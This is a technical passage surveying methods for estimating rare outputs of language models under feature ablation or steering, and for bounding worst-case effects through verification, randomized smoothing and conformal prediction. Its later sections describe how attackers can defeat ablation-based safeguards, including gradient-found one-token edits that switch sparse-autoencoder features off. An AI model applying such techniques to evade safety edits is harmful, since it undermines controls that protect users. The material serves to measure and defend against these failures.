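3. Make helpful tokens more likely, by setting $q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\, e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$. A lower value of the constant $T$ concentrates the sampling more.
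4. Draw a new batch from this $q$, update the scores, and repeat. The final estimate is the average of the weighted results from all batches.

This sampler misses targets that depend on combinations of tokens. If the target appears only when the last two tokens match, no single token helps on its own. The other sampler therefore uses the logit $z_t(x)$ of the whole input, with $q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{z_t(x)/T}$. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the sampler takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it uses gradients to choose a one-token replacement to propose, then accepts or rejects the proposal by the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to $q$ in the long run.

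### What importance sampling can guarantee

The weighted estimate averages exactly $\theta$, provided $q$ gives a positive probability to every input that can produce the output. It is also never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $20\,\theta$ at most 5% of the time. An estimate of one in a million thus gives a 95% *lower* limit of one in 20 million. These results hold only approximately for the random walk, because a walk of finite length does not sample exactly from $q$.

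An upper limit is harder to get. If the output also occurs on inputs that $q$ rarely draws, the estimate will usually be too low, and often zero. With no hits in $n$ independent draws, the 95% upper limit is about

$$\frac{3\, w_{\max}}{n} ,$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight of any input that could produce the output. This improves on the rule of three only if $q$ raises the probability of *every* such input, including those nobody has found. For zero-ablation and the next token, the researcher knows this. Drawing only firing prompts makes each of them 20 times likelier, so $w_{\max} = 1/20$, and 3,000 of them give the same 0.005% as before. For an arbitrary rare output, no such knowledge is available. Mixing $q$ with the original distribution, as CIF does for interventions, keeps $w_{\max}$ from growing large but doesn't bring it below 1.

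### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Some outputs have triggers that no practical search can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Their activation extrapolation methods fit a distribution to the activations or logits on ordinary inputs, then calculate the probability of the target output under that distribution.

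The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

1. Run the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and record the last activation before the logits. Rescale these activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Find the shortest vector in this space that would make the model output $t$, and take its direction.
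3. Split every activation into its component along this direction and the remainder.
4. Combine the component from each input with the remainder from every other input, and report the share of these $n^2$ combinations that would output $t$.

With 65,000 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the target appears when both parts are unusually large, and each is large on 1 input in 1,000. QLD would estimate a rate of one in a million. If the second part is large on 1% of the inputs where the first is, the true rate is ten in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs would probably contain no input where both are large, so the error would not show up in the data. More data would not remove the error. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but levelled off at a worse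 score than importance sampling.

They scored each estimate $\hat\theta$ by the Itakura-Saito loss, $\theta/\hat\theta - \ln(\theta/\hat\theta) - 1$. An estimate that is ten times too high costs 1.4, and one that is ten times too low costs 6.7. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution for the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
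| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but even its lowest average loss is about the same as that from overestimating every probability tenfold. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens. This adjustment improved the scores, but nobody could make it in practice.

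### Multilevel splitting and a fairer score

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this correction, on the same models, distributions and range of probabilities. They also added a new method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $s$ be the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target when $s$ reaches zero. For rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, and $L_0 = -\infty$,

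$$\Pr(s \geq 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\left(s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1}\right) .$$

If each factor is 40%, fifteen of them multiply to about one in a million. The method applies this to the model's final activations:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs, and set the threshold so that 40% of them score above it.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
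3. Move each copy by 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold. A distribution fitted to ordinary activations guides the steps, so the copies spread out but stay among plausible values.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived.

With ideal sampling, the estimate is unbiased for the *fitted* distribution, but that distribution may differ from the real one where accuracy matters most. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 targets for hexadecimal strings. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with 8% for the heavier-tailed distribution they chose. The method may also reach activations that no text could produce.

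Their scoring rule, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, stays finite when an estimate is zero:

$$\theta^{\,\alpha - 2 - \gamma} \int_{\theta}^{\hat\theta} (t - \theta)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents an infinite loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$, estimates that are too low or too high by the same factor cost about the same, while a higher $\alpha$ penalizes low ones more. A positive $\gamma$ gives more weight to the rarest events. With $\alpha = 2$ and both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ at zero, the formula is the Itakura-Saito loss. The table shows average losses for the models with one, two and four layers, at $\gamma = 0$:

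| Method | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

Importance sampling now ranks last because it often finds no trigger and returns zero. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the penalty for estimating zero for a one-in-a-million output is more than 1,000 points, compared with about 3 for a tenfold error. Wu and Hilton's correction had replaced those zeros with a reasonable guess. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in QLD that had made it look worse than it was.

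Multilevel splitting has the lowest loss when overestimates and underestimates count equally, but QLD has the lowest when underestimates count more, because it tends to overestimate. QLD is therefore more conservative, but its estimate is not an upper bound. Neither method is accurate. A constant hundredfold error would give a loss of about 16 points at $\alpha = 1.5$, which is less than the average loss for multilevel splitting in every model, though a few very bad estimates can dominate such averages.

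The advantage of multilevel splitting is also less certain than it appears in the table. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, the reference value is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. If targets that occurred fewer than 20 times are excluded, multilevel splitting no longer beats QLD in every model at $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0$. It also takes several hundred times as long. Parulekar and Liu describe its results as empirical estimates, not certified bounds.

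### Extrapolating from the highest scores

When a model samples its output, each prompt has its own probability of producing an unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more prompts. They convert each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$ and assume that, for high scores,

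$$\ln \Pr(\psi > u) \approx a u + b .$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Under this fit, $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose that under steering, the top 1% of prompts give an unwanted token a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as prompts become ten times rarer. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold step, it reaches 1.8 after four more, so the worst of ten million prompts should give the token a probability of about 16%. But in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 0.1% is a single prompt. If that prompt had given the token a probability of $10^{-5}$ instead, the forecast would be 0.4%.

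Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to look, but they came without error bars, and the tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts.

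Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but only far enough into the tail, and the test may not reach that far. Suppose steering makes the unwanted token 90% likely on one prompt in 100,000, such as questions about one obscure statute, and practically impossible on all others. A test of 3,000 prompts would contain no such question 97% of the time. The line would then be fitted only to harmless prompts, and it would not predict the roughly 90 times the token would appear in ten million uses.

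### Rare outputs caused by an edit

These three papers estimate how often an unedited model produces an output, as do the other rare-event methods that Parulekar and Liu review. But a model with an ablated or steered feature is also a model, so the same methods can run on it. If the edited model outputs token $t$ at rate $\theta_{\text{edit}}$ and the original at rate $\theta_0$, the share of prompts on which only the edited model outputs $t$ lies between $\theta_{\text{edit}} - \theta_0$ and $\theta_{\text{edit}}$. When the original almost never outputs $t$, estimating $\theta_{\text{edit}}$ is enough to estimate this share.

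For zero-ablation, the overall rate is again the firing rate times the rate among prompts where the feature fires, so multilevel splitting should use the feature firing as its first threshold. An ordinary sample gives an exact confidence interval for the firing rate, and only the rate among firing prompts needs extrapolation. The researcher should fit the activation distribution only to ablated runs on those prompts.

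Importance sampling also needs the probability of every prompt, which nobody knows for real users' prompts. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model as the input distribution. Its probabilities can be computed, but the result then applies to the prompts it generates, not to those users write. QLD and multilevel splitting need only a sample of prompts.

For longer answers, the closest published method is in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how often the unedited model's sampled answer to one fixed prompt is harmful. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. To estimate each rate with fewer samples, the method draws answers from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers and weights each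 one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model.

Because such ratios multiply over tokens, Angell and colleagues steer only the first part of an answer and let the original model write the rest, where every ratio is 1. They also mix the token probabilities of the steered and original models. Their estimates generally agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the direct estimates used 10,000 samples per request, so they can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000, and the paper reports some as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

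Their work uses steering to sample, and its target is the unsteered model. A researcher studying steering itself would make the steered model the target and sample answers from a model steered more strongly, or in a direction that favours the side effect. The researcher can compute both models' probabilities, so the weights are exact. As before, Markov's inequality turns the estimate into a lower limit on the rate, but not an upper one.

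The estimate also covers only one prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the probability from about one in a million to 19% in the model Phi-4. The rule of three would therefore still apply to the average over users' prompts, even if the probabilities for 3,000 prompts were known exactly.

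## Adversarial prompts and worst-case bounds

If 3,000 prompts produce no serious side effect, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of such effects. That limit applies to prompts drawn at random from the reference distribution. An attacker instead searches for a prompt that causes a serious side effect and sends it every time.

### A 0.1% failure rate and an attacker who always succeeds

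If a prompt scores 1 when steering causes the side effect and 0 otherwise, the average effect is

$$\theta = \sum_x P(x)\, Y(x) ,$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ under the reference distribution. Suppose the side effect occurs on a long, odd prompt that ordinary users would send once in $10^{30}$ messages. This prompt adds $10^{-30}$ to $\theta$, and no realistic sample would contain it. An attacker who sends only this prompt succeeds every time, even though the average failure rate is below 0.1%. Density-ratio bounds don't help, because the attacker makes the prompt $10^{30}$ times likelier than before.

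A low $\theta$ doesn't limit how many different prompts fail. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Users write only a tiny fraction of them, so the side effect could occur on nearly all the others while $\theta$ stays low.

An attacker may not need much skill either. If the true rate of the side effect is exactly 0.1%, someone who tries 3,000 ordinary prompts has a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If 1% of all messages come from attackers who always succeed, the overall rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

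Zero-ablation has one worst-case bound: it has no effect on the next token when the feature doesn't fire on the prompt, even if an attacker wrote the prompt. Whether this helps depends on the purpose of the ablation. If a company removes the legal-text feature because it seems unimportant, an attacker has to make the feature fire to cause damage. But if the company removes it to stop the assistant from giving legal advice, an attacker would want to get that advice without making the feature fire, since the ablation would then have no effect.

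### Switching features with one token

Attackers can often control whether a feature fires. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for single-token changes to short texts that would turn features on or off in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In their main experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, they switched over 60% of the selected features, and about 90% when the aim was to turn a feature off. These are averages over attacks at every position in the text, so an attacker who picks the best position would do better. The search consistently failed to turn on the least active features, probably because many of them never fire on any input.

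The attacks seemed to change the model itself much less. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect concepts such as harmfulness or positive sentiment in a text. After the attacks, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often. An attack can therefore silence features while the model still represents the text's general topic, and ablating those features would not remove that representation. However, Li and colleagues measured features only at the last token, after adding a phrase that prompts the model to say what the sentence is about. A feature that is silent there may still fire at earlier tokens, where an ablation at every position would remove it.

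Ordinary synonyms disrupted the features less. When one word was replaced, 66–73% of the most active features stayed the same, and none of the selected single features switched on or off. But the selected features had the highest or lowest activations, so the single-feature result may not hold for features close to their firing threshold.

### Feature overlap under paraphrases

Ladner and Althoff tested five model families with three levels of rewording: one synonym, synonyms for all content words before a target word, and a full rephrasing by a language model. They used Wikipedia sentences with target words that have many meanings, which makes the test harder. For each sentence, they recorded the activations at the target word under the different wordings and computed the smallest box containing them, which sets a range for each coordinate. They then searched this box for the activation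 whose 20 most active features differed most from the original 20.

The table gives the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. If 10 of the 20 features remain, the index is $10/30 = 0.33$. The first figure is the mean over layers, and the figure in brackets is for the worst layer.

| Model and dictionary | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
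|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.62 (0.45) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.59 (0.35) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.33 (0.20) | 0.31 (0.20) |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.30) |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.42 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.20) |
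| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.45 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.33) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.29 (0.18) | 0.20 (0.12) |

Ladner and Althoff emphasize drops of 73% and 95%, but both come from the worst layer of GPT-2's SAE, the most fragile dictionary they tested. The overlaps behind these figures are upper limits on the worst overlap within each box, since a better search might find a lower one.

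On the other hand, a box contains many activations that no sentence produces. One example sentence asks how someone could "culture" a laboratory sample, and the allowed changes include replacing "someone" with "somebody". The search found a point in the box at which all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight, but this doesn't show that typing "somebody" has the same effect. The overlap between real paraphrases could be considerably higher than the table suggests.

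### Proving that a transcoder stays close to its MLP

A search can show that a large mismatch exists, but only a proof can rule out a larger one. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to its MLP on a set of activations $\mathcal{H}$ if

$$\max_j \left| \mathrm{MLP}(x)_j - \mathrm{TC}(x)_j \right| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{H},$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates of the output. For an SAE, the activation $x$ itself takes the place of the MLP's output. They prove such bounds by reachability analysis, which computes a set that is certain to contain every possible output:

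1. Start with the box of activations $\mathcal{H}$ and compute the exact range of each feature's value before the nonlinearity.
2. If a ReLU feature's range is entirely negative, its activation is zero. If the range is entirely positive, the ReLU changes nothing. If the range includes zero, replace the ReLU by a straight line plus an error margin wide enough to contain the true curve.
3. Carry the lines and margins through the decoder, and do the same for the MLP.
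4. Subtract the transcoder's line from the MLP's and add up the error margins. If the result always lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the bound holds.
5. Repeat with different values of $\delta$ to find the smallest one the method can prove.

For example, suppose the MLP outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the transcoder outputs $0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The largest true difference is 0.1. On this range, the ReLU lies within 0.25 of the line $0.5x + 0.25$, so the MLP's output is $0.5x + 0.25 \pm 0.25$ and the transcoder's is $0.45x + 0.225 \pm 0.225$. Subtracting these gives $0.05x + 0.025 \pm 0.475$, so the method's bound is 0.55. This bound is valid but more than five times too high, because the method treats the two error margins as unrelated. If $x$ lay between 0 and 1, both functions would be straight lines and the method would give exactly 0.1.

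The proofs take a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop, and they work even for a Llama SAE with 131,072 features, which keeps only the 32 most active. For full rephrasings at layer 1, the method could not determine whether each of 131,037 features would be among those 32. The median proven bound was 1.9, about ten times the largest mismatch the search found.

In GPT-2, the mismatch grows in later layers. The search also finds larger mismatches there, so loose proofs are not the only cause.

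### Retraining for tighter bounds

To tighten the bounds, Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with a loss that also penalizes the size of the set of possible errors. This reduced the proven bound by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made the clean reconstruction slightly worse.

The remaining bounds are still large, with a median of about 50 and values above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. In a separate test, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30 for very small boxes of ±0.01 but lowered it for larger boxes, for example from 320 to 95 at ±0.1. Retraining can also change which features fire and what they do, so bounds on ablating the old features would not apply to the new SAE.

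The method can also prove that some features stay among the top 20. A feature is certain to remain if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible activation. Only 2 to 3 of the original 20 passed this test in the GPT-2 SAE. Ladner and Althoff think the model is a likely reason, since GPT-2 already changes its next-token prediction on 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful dictionary should show different features when the model computes something different. But the test is also strict. It compares one feature's lowest value with the others' highest values, even if no single activation produces both, so more than three features may remain in practice.

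The 21% is not an ablation effect, because it compares different wordings and not the model with and without an edit.

These proofs cover one layer at a time, and each box comes from activations the researchers observed, so another combination of synonyms may produce an activation outside it. Verifying a whole model would require showing that every possible output of one block lies within the next block's box, but at layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small. Even a tiny $\delta$ would not limit what ablating a feature does to the next token.

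### A worst-case bound on an ablation

For that, a verifier has to compare the final outputs with and without the ablation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for small image networks. They want to keep a circuit $C$ and ablate everything else, and they require

$$\left\| f_C(z) - f(z) \right\| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ near the chosen images},$$

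where $f$ is the full network and $f_C$ is the network with the other components set to zero. To prove this, they join the two networks into one that takes a single image and outputs both results, so the verifier can bound the difference. If only one component is ablated, this is exactly a worst-case bound on the effect of that ablation.

Their algorithm removes components one at a time, as long as the verifier confirms that the bound still holds. They compared it with a version that checks only sampled images:

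| Image data | Sampled circuits that met the worst-case bound | Time, sampling | Time, verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits met the bound, and they were only slightly larger. Agreement on a few sampled images was therefore poor evidence of agreement on slightly altered ones. But verification took thousands of times longer, even for networks far smaller than a language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The bound also covers only small changes to the chosen images.

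### Random rewordings

An approach that takes less computation is to specify how prompts may change and sample from those changes. Suppose each of a prompt's ten content words can be kept or replaced with one of three synonyms, which gives $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible wordings. If ablating the legal-text feature changes the top token on none of 300 randomly sampled wordings, then with 95% confidence it changes the top token on at most 1% of all the wordings. That could still be about 10,000 wordings, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

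In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose a similar relaxation, called soft stability, for explanations of a model's predictions. Their reason is that stricter certificates tend to be too conservative.

The researcher can test every prompt in a small set. The same prompt has only 30 variants with one word replaced by a synonym, so the researcher can prove a worst-case bound for those 30 by running each with and without the ablation. Neither approach covers words outside the synonym list or sentences with a different structure.

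### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote over its answers. *CluCERT* (2025) does this for text by masking some words and replacing them with similar ones. An attacker who changes a few words can then influence only some of the votes.

A simpler version masks each word independently with probability $p$. Let $S(x)$ be the average ablation score over masked copies of $x$, and let $x'$ differ from $x$ in $r$ words. Anani and colleagues' argument for deleted examples also applies to masked words. The mask hides all $r$ changed words with probability $p^r$, so $|S(x') - S(x)| \leq 1 - p^r$. With $p = 0.9$, changing one word can shift the average by at most 0.10, three words by 0.27 and ten words by 0.65. If ablation changes the top token on 3% of the masked copies, it does so on at most 13% after any one-word replacement.

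However, these copies are missing 90% of their words, so the average is weak evidence of what ablation does on the complete prompt. Masking only half the words preserves more of the meaning, but then changing one word can shift the average by 0.5. The guarantee protects users only if the deployed system also answers by voting over masked copies.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) favors smoothing for large models because it works with any model, and describes versions for synonyms, added suffixes and insertions. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), smoothing is the most scalable certification method, but it needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. It was also designed for classification. It applies easily to a change in the top token, but a long answer must first be sorted into a category, for instance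 by a judge model.

A certificate doesn't cover prompts with more than $r$ changed words, or kinds of changes that the noise doesn't imitate. For example, masking words in place gives no protection against inserted words. A certificate also compares a prompt only with its neighbours, so it doesn't help if the attacker's prompt is unlike any the researcher has tested.

### Conformal limits for altered prompts

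Conformal prediction can use the same idea to keep its guarantee when someone alters a prompt. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes the standard method, which smooths the score so that an attacker can raise it by at most a known amount $M$, then adds $M$ to the cut-off.

For example, suppose a researcher computes the smoothed ablation effect $S$ on 999 firing prompts, and the 950th smallest value is 0.12. A new firing prompt then has a smoothed effect of at most 0.12 with 95% probability. When it does, no one-word replacement can raise that effect above $0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22$ at $p = 0.9$, so the 95% guarantee covers all one-word replacements at once.

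The original prompt still has to come from the reference distribution. The method covers an ordinary user's prompt after an attacker has changed one word, but not a prompt that the attacker wrote from scratch. It also doesn't cover larger changes or the 5% of ordinary prompts that may exceed the cut-off anyway.

The method's intervals are often wide. In practice, the researcher estimates $S$ from a limited number of masked copies, and a strict guarantee has to allow for the estimation error. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that a corrected version of the original method often produces trivial prediction sets. Two alternatives relax the guarantee:

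- *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) covers only a chosen share of the alterations, drawn from a stated distribution. The rest remain uncovered, and an attacker can choose one of those.
- *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs one noisy copy per input instead of many, but its coverage is an average over the random noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can break the guarantee.

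### Choosing between a proof and a sample

The main argument for worst-case bounds is that they hold for every input in a stated set, including any an attacker picks from it. This matters most when ablation or steering serves as a safeguard, because people then have a reason to defeat it. But existing proofs cover only single layers of small language models, or whole image networks that are even smaller. The bounds are often loose, and they cover small changes to an input, but an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

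Sampling works at any scale and measures the intended effect directly. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, compute a certificate for predictive loss that is similar to the one based on their Sparse Semantic Dimension and is informative for models as large as Llama-3-8B. The certificate is an average-case counterpart to Ladner and Althoff's proofs. It includes the effect of reconstruction errors on the final output, but prompts that users seldom send hardly affect the bound, even if the SAE fails badly on them.

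A researcher can also include an attack in the score. They draw 1,000 prompts from the reference distribution, run the same attack on each with a fixed budget, and score a prompt 1 if the attack succeeds. If it never succeeds, the exact binomial method gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its success rate on new prompts from that distribution, with 95% confidence. A stronger attack, or the same one with a larger budget, could still succeed much more often. If the attack tries every variant of a prompt with one word replaced by a synonym, no other attack limited to those variants can succeed on more prompts, so the 0.3% bound applies to the share of prompts with any failing variant.
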